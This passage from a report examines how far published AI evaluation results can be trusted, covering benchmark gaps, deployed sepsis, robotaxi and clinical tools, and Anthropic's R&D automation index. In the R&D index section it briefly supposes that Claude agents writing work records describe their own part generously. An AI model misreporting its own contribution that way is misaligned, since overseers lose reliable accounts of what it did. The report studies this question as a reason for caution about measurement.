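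The comparison used one model per developer, Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's case, so it also left out a much larger gap on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. That gap is more than three standard errors and would have been a clear mismatch. Epoch AI believes that different settings caused it, but says that test administrators often don't report their prompt or their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

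Outside scores can also be wrong. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A developer that accepted any clear answer would have reported higher and arguably better scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal systematic errors in its own method.

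### What a hundred thousand results leave out

Eight scores on one test can't show how developers report results in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published test results and shows readers what each one lacks. (Reuel also led the work on social-impact reporting described earlier.) On 4 June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests that many developers use).

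The test results come from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that records who ran each test and, where known, the settings. Software splits each record into single scores, so a suite of five tests and their average becomes six entries. It then matches different names for the same thing, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model, and groups the scores by model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule). The system then checks:

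- whether the record includes the basic settings that someone would need to re-run the test
- how much of a 28-field form the benchmark's documentation fills in
- who reported the score, and whether anyone else did
- whether scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic re-run setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
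| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | Pairs that more than one party reported |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric |

The basic settings are only the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the test setup, plan and limits for agent tests. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Every combination with an agent test lacked the plan and the limits. Even with all of these settings, an outsider might not get the same score, because the check doesn't cover the hardware or the random seed. The documentation form for the median benchmark was also only 10.7% complete.

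For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries included none of the basic test settings, while outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published their settings somewhere the collection doesn't cover, so these figures describe the collection, not everything that developers disclosed. But a grader who relied on the collection would very rarely have enough information to re-run a test.

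The 98.2% doesn't mean that developers are usually the only source. Of the collection's 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 have scores only from third parties. Developers reported 27 of GPT-5's 213 results. Developers were most often the only source for tests of agents (15.1%), the category that includes customer-support agents, followed by general tests (12.5%). They were least often the only source for safety tests (0.8%).

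These shares are rough because an AI model sorted the benchmarks into categories by name alone, and people corrected some of its choices. The collection also misses some results. It lists GPT-5's FrontierMath score as reported only by the developer, even though Epoch AI runs that maths test itself.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* tells readers to treat a developer's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact" and warns them not to treat a missing value as a low score.

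### Two rates of disagreement

The team calculated both disagreement figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, from the same scores but divided by different totals. The 7.2%, or about 65 pairs, is a share of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark (1.8% of 49,865) that had results from more than one party. Parties reporting the same pair can use different metrics, however. The team found only 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and the scores in 94 of them (51.9%) differed by more than 5% of the scale.

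The 181 groups cover at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the roughly 900 pairs seem to have had no comparable scores. The 7.2% apparently counts all of those as pairs without a disagreement. The 51.9% is therefore a better measure of how often two published scores differ when they are supposed to measure the same thing. It is a poor estimate for AI results in general, since the 181 groups are a tiny and unusual part of the collection.

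Neither figure measures how often developers overstate their scores. The organisations that disagree may both be outsiders, and the check doesn't record whose score was higher. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.2, which Meta developed, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. They may have tested different models, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes.

Some of the 94 disagreements probably compare scores on different tests, and name-matching errors could produce more such cases. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names of each type, the name-matching software had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, about a third of results would have at least one wrong name.

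The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. On a 30-question maths test, each question is worth 3.3 points, so a two-question difference would trigger the warning, even though running the same model twice could easily produce it. On a 12,000-question test with scores near 70%, chance would rarely separate two results by more than about 1 point, but a 4-point gap would not trigger the warning. The check also compares the highest score with the lowest, so a benchmark with more reporters will tend to show more disagreement even if all of them test equally well.

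A single threshold for agreement also means different things at different points on the scale. Scores of 95% and 99% would count as agreeing, although the higher score means a fifth as many mistakes.

### An average gap of five points

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), the broadest comparison of developers' and outsiders' scores, found that developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 matched scores on 15 benchmarks. The data run to 20 March 2026, so they leave out the leading models released since then. The gap did not clearly differ between American and Chinese developers, so this study gives a grader no reason to trust one group's scores more than the other's.

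The project drew mainly on Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own scores. Together they supplied more than 7,000 scores, and Epoch AI supplied a few hundred more. Most could not be compared because only one side had tested the model on that benchmark. An AI model matched the names and helped judge whether the scores in each pair were produced by comparable methods.

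An average gap of 5.0 points is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's seven scores, where the interval for the average gap had an upper end of about 3 points. The difference may arise because GPQA Diamond leaves a developer few choices, since its questions are fixed and each has one correct letter. Tests that involve writing code or using tools depend more on the setup. This is a guess, and matching errors could also account for some of the difference. If the software paired a developer's score at a model's highest reasoning setting with an outsider's score at a lower setting, the gap would show only the effect of the setting.

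SPAR's *How We Built This* lists sparse coverage and reliance on a single AI model for verification as weaknesses, and it reports 27 problems found in an audit of the method. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary rule for excluding outliers. The page also describes a model with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, even though the average is 5.0. The p-value for the comparison between countries is 0.29 on the project's home page but 0.13 in Donahue (2026), *About This Project*. The direction of the gap is believable, but the 5.0 figure needs independent confirmation.

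The interval can also be used to estimate how much the gaps vary, which the research in medicine and education mostly didn't report. An interval about 3 points wide, from 194 pairs, implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. The gaps must vary widely, with many developers' scores close to the outside score or below it and others far above. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 11, the earlier error model would adjust the support agent's 78% to an estimate of 73%, with an interval from about 51% to 95%. That range is too wide to be useful, and probably wider than it should be, because the 11 points include the outsiders' errors as well as the developers'.

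A larger study of how far developers overstate their scores looks possible. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores and found 824 outside scores from Artificial Analysis for the same models on the same benchmarks, four times as many pairs as SPAR had. But the paper is about how to combine scores into a ranking, and it uses the pairs to test whether repeated measurements distort that ranking, not to measure overstatement.

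### The same model in two setups

Some of the largest gaps between scores arise without any disagreement about the facts. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores from the same day. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around a model during a test), which is the same for every developer's model. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

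ARC Prize ran both tests, so the 37-point gap, more than seven times the average in SPAR's comparison, has nothing to do with who did the measuring. Both scores are correct. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" fits only the 99.9% score, so a grader would need to know which setup a buyer was going to use.

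Small choices in how a test is run can also change a score. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper presenting a language model, re-scored several rival models with one fixed method and compared the results with the rivals' published scores. Over 18 comparisons the median difference was about 2 points, in either direction. On two coding tests the difference was about 13 points. For example, Dream-7B had a published score of 57.9% on HumanEval, but the paper measured 44.5%. The paper attributed the two large gaps to the rivals' choices about how the model generates its answer and how the scoring software cleans it up. The team was not an independent checker, since it had an interest in its own model comparing well, but it published the differences and explained them.

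OpenAI and Anthropic haven't always used the same tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding benchmark. OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them from early 2025, and Anthropic has run all 500 since Claude 4. A model that solved 80% of the 477 could score anywhere between 76% and 81% on the full set. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that choices like these at every stage of testing make any two scores hard to compare. Developers often compare them anyway, and *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports.

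Sometimes scores differ because the developer and the outside evaluator tested different models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when other models solved fewer than 2%. After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch AI, which compiled the problems, measured about 10%. With a few hundred problems in each test, a 15-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

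TechCrunch (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*, gave likely reasons for the gap. OpenAI had probably given the model more computing time or better tools, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 was also a different version, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had disclosed some of this. One of its researchers said at the announcement that the score used aggressive computing settings, and OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. But many people remembered the 25% without the conditions. The claim that OpenAI had solved a quarter of the problems in a demanding internal test could earn a fairly high grade, but the claim that customers' o3 would do the same was wrong.

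Epoch AI was not fully independent either, because OpenAI had paid for most of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence of its impartiality.

### Outside scores that a developer selects

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes a problem that readers could not see, whereas a careful reader could find the second score in the ARC Prize and FrontierMath cases. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to produce a ranking that developers often quote. The researchers found that some developers could test several private versions of a model there and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

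The public cast the votes and the site calculated the scores, so on most scales this would count as third-party evidence. The bias comes afterwards, when the developer picks the highest-scoring version. As calculated earlier, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors too high on average, even if every vote was fair. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the site, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. He had a stake in the site, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

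Epoch AI's comparison also includes Llama 4. Meta's reported GPQA score was 2.8 points above the outside one, a gap that could easily be chance. A good match on GPQA is weak evidence about a developer's other results, because a developer may report one test in an ordinary way and still benefit from selection on another. The number of versions a developer tried matters to a grader even when somebody else ran the test.

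### When the test itself is faulty

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and asks for a fix, which is then checked by test code. OpenAI had people screen the 500 tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones, but announced in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

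OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had test code that rejected correct fixes. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly could still lose up to 16 points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores, because a model that remembers the accepted fix can pass even an unfair test.

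An independent laboratory running the same model on the same 500 tasks would reject the same correct fixes and reward the same remembered answers. Its score would probably be close to the developer's, and a reader might take the agreement as confirmation. Epoch AI, which ran the benchmark itself for its public database of results, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. SPAR likewise states that its comparison can't detect models that developers have trained on the test questions.

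The same could happen with the support agent. If the company's automated scorer accepted polite replies that left customers without their refunds, an outsider using that scorer on the same 430 tickets would also get about 78%. To detect the error, someone would have to use a different scorer or call the customers.

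## Published results from systems already in use

Epoch AI could check developers' GPQA scores by asking the same models the same 198 questions. An outsider can't do that with a system already in use, because its past interactions with patients, passengers or customers can't be repeated. If the support company reports that its agent resolved 78% of a client's tickets last month, a checker needs the conversations, which the company and its client hold, and a way to find out whether the customers got their refunds.

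It is even harder to show that the agent does better than the client's staff, because that requires knowing how the staff would have done with the same tickets. If the client sends simple requests to the agent and difficult ones to its staff, the two resolution rates aren't comparable. If the client has moved every customer to the agent, there is no comparison group, and only the client knows how its staff did before.

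A system can also change the data that people use to judge it. A hospital's infection alarm may prompt a doctor to order a test, and researchers may later take that order as a sign that the patient was infected. The builder may also have updated the system by the time an outside study appears.

These obstacles have mattered much more for some systems than for others, as four published results show.

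### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's news report *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's information sheet gave an AUC (the accuracy measure used for the reoffending tools) of 0.76 to 0.83.

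In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested Epic's sepsis model on close to 40,000 of their own hospitalisations and measured an AUC of 0.63, lower than Epic had reported. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's press release on the study, gives two reasons for the difference. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

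Timing matters because antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system. In that study, the model looked accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already suspected it.

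Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company had measured how well the model agreed with billing records and clinicians' actions, while the hospital wanted a warning before its clinicians noticed.

Epic disputed the study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the formula and inputs, and that its accuracy figures were on its customer website. The researchers needed only the scores the model had given and a record of what happened to each patient, and their hospital had both.

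Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for the company's own figures on the new version.

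| Version | Who measured it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan Medicine, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Several outside validations | 0.47–0.83 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both the 2021 study, which found that the first version performed far below Epic's figure, and the 2026 study, which found that the second version was consistent with it. The table shows that the first version's results depended heavily on the hospital. Results at some hospitals would have confirmed Epic's claim, while at least one outside validation found that the model did slightly worse than guessing.

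A hospital tool can disappoint in practice even when its reported AUC is accurate. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four systems, 0.92, and its team set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 20% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, because the condition was rare, at 1.8% of encounters. Across the four systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

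Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the cases before the exclusion. A hospital that gets blood results back faster would exclude fewer patients.

The hospitals' records were also limited as evidence because the team identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Untreated patients therefore weren't counted as having sepsis, and an alert that prompted those orders could have helped create the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues thought this probably didn't explain their results, because sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch and the first version had already been sending alerts. They would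 have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. All four had also adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that adjustment.

Even the rule for counting predictions affects the result. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and a researcher can evaluate either each patient's highest score or every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, reports that the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 when judged on each patient's highest score and 0.62 when judged on every score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* likewise found that the accuracy of a model one health system trained itself varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.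 Unlike readers of the vendor's information sheet, hospital researchers can make these choices themselves.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, has published safety figures for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in the car who could take over. Some of the collisions it reported were simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In one, the Waymo car would have hit the vehicle in front. Waymo explained that the other driver had cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. Outsiders could not check the simulation or Waymo's interpretation of the driver's motive.

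Since 2021 the US road safety regulator's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used these reports in a 2024 study of 7.1 million miles without a human driver. They compared Waymo's crashes with published rates for human drivers, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and crashes that people don't report. Crashes with any reported injury were 80% less frequent, and crashes reported to the police 55% less frequent. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

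The order largely removes Waymo's control over the crash count. Waymo still writes the reports, but it can't publish only a good month, and other people can count the same crashes. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, and the national mileage figure comes from Waymo. The company's authors also chose the human benchmark and the adjustments to it.

These choices would have to be badly wrong to reverse the finding. If Waymo's true crash rate matched the human rate, a 55% reduction would appear only if the company had overstated its mileage by a factor of about 2.2, or if the human benchmark was 2.2 times too high. For the 80% reduction, the factor would be 5. Smaller errors could still mean that a reported 80% reduction is really 70%, so the evidence that there is a benefit is stronger than the evidence for its size.

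California regulators also collect mileage data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) combines these data with the federal crash reports to compare companies in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark over about a million miles, while Cruise had significantly more over about three-quarters of a million. Both companies had filed under the same rules. However, one of the two sets of human driving data came from Cruise's website, so the analysis still relied partly on a company it was evaluating.

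*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have, which an outsider can do without knowing how far the cars drove. Suppose intersection crashes make up 20 of every 100 human crashes. If a driverless service halves all crashes but cuts intersection crashes by 90%, it will have 2 intersection crashes among 50, so their share falls from 20% to 4%. The paper covers every company that reports under the order, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's, which showed especially large reductions at intersections. But the shares would be the same if Waymo had driven half as far, so the method can't confirm that crashes fell overall.

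Insurance claims are another measure of safety. People file them when they say a car damaged their property or injured them, and insurers record them to settle them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re produced the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent, although its outcome data come from a different source than the crash reports.

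The mandatory reports and the claims offset much of the concern about the company's authorship, but they do less to address changes in the service. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, so the 56.7-million-mile study covers about a third of them. A rate that pools several years also averages over different software and cities. Serious crashes are rare, so even when minor crashes fall by a large amount, the effect on deaths is less certain.

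### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool AI Consult uses an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's work during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda reported the results together in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). OpenAI built the model and Penda runs the tool, so both are first parties under the ISO/IEC definitions.

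The team studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had access to AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Physicians then reviewed visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For example, if 25 of every 100 visits would have included a diagnostic error without the tool, 21 would with it.

Penda decided which clinicians had the tool, so it could compare them with a group without it in the same network over the same period. An outsider could hardly have set up this comparison. Epic's and Waymo's evaluators had to use past records or human benchmarks from elsewhere. Penda's control over its clinics produced a better comparison, which is a reason not to treat its involvement only as a source of bias.

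The error ratings are harder to verify. Physicians rate visits afterwards from written notes, and AI Consult also points out gaps in those notes. Fuller notes might make a visit look safer than an identical one with thin notes, or they might expose a mistake that would otherwise have stayed hidden. To find out how much this matters, an outsider would need to re-rate the visits from the patients' records, which Penda holds. Unlike a robotaxi crash, a missed diagnosis doesn't normally lead to a report to a regulator or a claim to an insurer. A lower error count from the raters also doesn't establish that patients recovered better.

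Before AI Consult, Penda had built reminders based on decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of situations its clinicians faced, and then an early assistant based on a language model. The team learned from that assistant that the tool had to step in at the right moments without swamping clinicians with alerts, and that they had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use it. Measuring the redesigned tool on new visits avoids the inflated score that comes from tuning and testing on the same cases. But the 16% comes from a clinic network with years of experience in such tools and a team that encouraged people to use this one. Another clinic could install the same software and get less from it, just as some school programmes work best under their developers.

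### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL3 ("collaborates"), the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

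Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. They also compared these with January's tasks and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by humans. This comparison matters because the 26% figure could be too high if staff had moved to new work that the index didn't count.

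The usual formula gives a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points for 15,000 tasks. The main doubt is whether the ratings are right, since an Anthropic model helped judge work done by Anthropic models. If 90% of tasks are truly at AL3 or AL4, and the rater wrongly moves one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the true share that Claude leads would be about 19%.

A constant bias in Claude's favor probably can't explain the whole rise. If AL3 tasks were already common in February and the rater had been moving one in ten of them up, the February share would have been well above 1%. A growing bias could explain it, for instance if agents wrote more of the records in August and described their own part generously.

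Anthropic stated some of these limits itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic also called the index a prototype. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's claim that other AI companies could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

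Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement from public information, because the tasks are in private messages and many involve unreleased models. Anthropic had argued in *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes information on the subject as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help, including the share of AI research spending that goes on capital. A company could calculate that from its accounts, without asking a model to rate anything.

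*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the outside study closest to this subject, though it tested how well agents do research, not how teams evaluate their own systems. Kirgis and colleagues ran "shadow evaluations" based on two unpublished research papers. For each paper, they gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 its central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's original authors to grade the result. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

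The result from Kirgis and colleagues doesn't contradict the 26%. Anthropic's index measures how much of a company's ordinary work Claude does under supervision, including many tasks where a person has set a clear goal. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole open-ended project on their own, which is closer to AL5, the level Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached. A company could have AI lead a quarter of its tasks even if AI failed at every project of this kind. The study also used only two papers, and authors who already have their own answer to a question may be hard to satisfy with a different one. It is better evidence against reading "leads" as "does the research" than against the figure itself.

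METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. It estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than re-rating the tasks behind the 26%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index and on scores for unreleased models.

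METR also saw informal polls in which staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, the work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody knows the real split, but the example shows how much a figure for individual tasks can differ from a figure for the company.

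Outside reviewers who are given access can also read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't judge most of this themselves because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for assessing the pace of research.

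### Which records made checking possible

Outsiders could test Epic's figures closely and Anthropic's hardly at all. Motive doesn't explain this difference, because all four companies stood to gain from a good result. The cases differ much more in who kept the records. Epic had the same interest in both versions of its model, yet its figure was far above Michigan's for the first version and consistent with the outside results for the second.

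| Published result | Who recorded the outcome | What an outsider needs from the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's AUC | The hospitals | The model's scores, which the hospitals already hold |
| Waymo's crash rates | Waymo under a legal duty, police and insurers | Mileage, except in California |
| AI Consult's error rates | Physicians rating Penda's visits | The patients' records |
| Anthropic's 26% | An agent based on Claude | The tasks, the work records and the ratings |

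The most useful records were kept for purposes other than evaluating the AI system. Hospitals record treatments to care for patients, and insurers record claims to pay them, so neither has much reason to make the system look good. Such records can still be poor measures, as the billing codes behind Epic's first figures were. But their errors don't depend on what the builder hoped to find, and an outsider who doubts one measure can often choose another from the same records.

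Storing the time of each system output also helped. The Michigan researchers knew when each score and each order had appeared, so they could remove scores that came after a doctor had acted. Without those times, they would have repeated Epic's error on their own patients. Similarly, Waymo's crash reports needed the total number of miles driven, because a crash count alone doesn't show whether the rate is high or low.

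For the support agent, the client could collect all of this without the company's help. Its accounts show which refunds it paid and when, and its own system could store every conversation with the time and the version of the agent that answered. The client could then count how many customers whose cases the agent marked as resolved got their refunds. A client that lets the company store the conversations and delete those the company considers invalid would have to trust the company's total.

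## What disclosure provides and what independent verification adds

A client that keeps its own records can measure the support agent's performance. Other readers of the 78% figure must rely on what the company publishes and what outsiders have checked. Outsiders can do some checks using only what the company discloses, but others require access to the agent or its customers.

### Five checks on one figure

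The easiest check is to read how the company got its number. If the report describes the tickets, the rule for "resolved" and the versions tried, a reader can notice that every ticket was about orders or refunds, or that 78% was the best of ten scores. Any informed reader can do this once the company discloses those details. But the reader has to trust that the description is accurate, and even an honest team may not know that its scorer counted too many tickets as resolved.

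An outsider who has the result for each ticket can check for miscounting and generous scoring. Suppose again that the company's scorer passed 10% of the tickets the agent failed. Then 10 or 11 of the 335 reported successes are actually failures. An outsider who re-scored 60 of the 335 at random would expect to find about two of these failures, and would find none about one time in eight. Re-scoring all 335 would catch every failure visible in the conversations, but they don't show whether a refund arrived. Because the tickets hold personal details, the company would probably have to limit this check to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

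Besides the data, the outsider needs the same version of the agent, the scoring code and the settings to re-run the test. Evaluation Cards found that published AI scores seldom include these details. A re-run catches wrong settings and some kinds of luck. If the company picked the best of ten equally good versions, the winner may have scored highest partly because it suited these particular tickets and partly because it happened to answer well that day. A re-run on the same tickets removes only the second kind of luck. If each kind contributed half of the variance, the re-run would score about 76.5% on average, halfway between the published 78% and the true rate of about 75%, and a reader could easily take that as confirmation of the published score.

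A new test uses tickets the company has never seen and the outsider's own rule for success, so it can catch tuning, unrepresentative tickets and all of the winner's curse. The company doesn't have to publish anything, because the outsider only needs access to the agent, which a retailer could get through a trial account. Small tests often miss real problems, though. If the true rate is 70% and the retailer tries 200 tickets, the gap from the published 78% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only a little over half the time.

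Measuring the agent in use, from the client's own records, reveals problems that no test before deployment can, such as an update that made the agent worse or a client that connected it badly.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Who can do it | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the method | Unsuitable tickets, a lenient rule, selection that the company reports | Any informed reader | Yes |
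| Re-analyse the data | Miscounting, generous scoring | Anyone with the result for each ticket | Only if the company can publish the tickets |
| Re-run the test | Wrong settings, a lucky run | Anyone with the tickets, the scoring code and the same version | Only if the company also releases that version |
| Run a new test | Tuning, unrepresentative tickets, picking the luckiest version | Anyone who can use the agent | No, it takes access to the agent |
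| Measure it in use | Later changes, poor installation, refunds that never arrived | The client, or someone it lets in | No, it takes the client's records |

Disclosure still helps an outsider who runs a new test to explain why the result differs from the developer's. If the retailer gets 70%, the agent may be worse than the company believes, or the retailer's tickets may be harder. The Michigan researchers could explain why their figure for the sepsis model was lower than Epic's because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. Without that definition, they would have had no basis for choosing between the two figures.

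### Grading openness and checking separately

Researchers have built these distinctions into two schemes for scientific papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, awards three kinds of badge relating to a study's "artifacts", meaning the code, data and other materials the researchers made for it.

- Artifacts Available means that the researchers have put the materials in a public archive.
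- Artifacts Evaluated means that reviewers have examined the materials. The basic version, Functional, requires them to be documented, complete and working, and Reusable asks for more.
- Results Validated means that another team has obtained the paper's main results. The badge reads Reproduced if that team used the original materials, and Replicated if it did without them.

A paper can earn any of these without the others. The support company could earn Artifacts Evaluated by showing reviewers its tickets in confidence, without publishing them. An outside team could replicate a paper's result even if the original team shared no materials. For a reproduction, the ACM requires the results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences must not change the paper's main claims.

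Neither Functional nor Reproduced would show whether the 430 tickets resemble those in a real queue. Functional concerns whether the materials work, and a result can be Reproduced using the same tickets.

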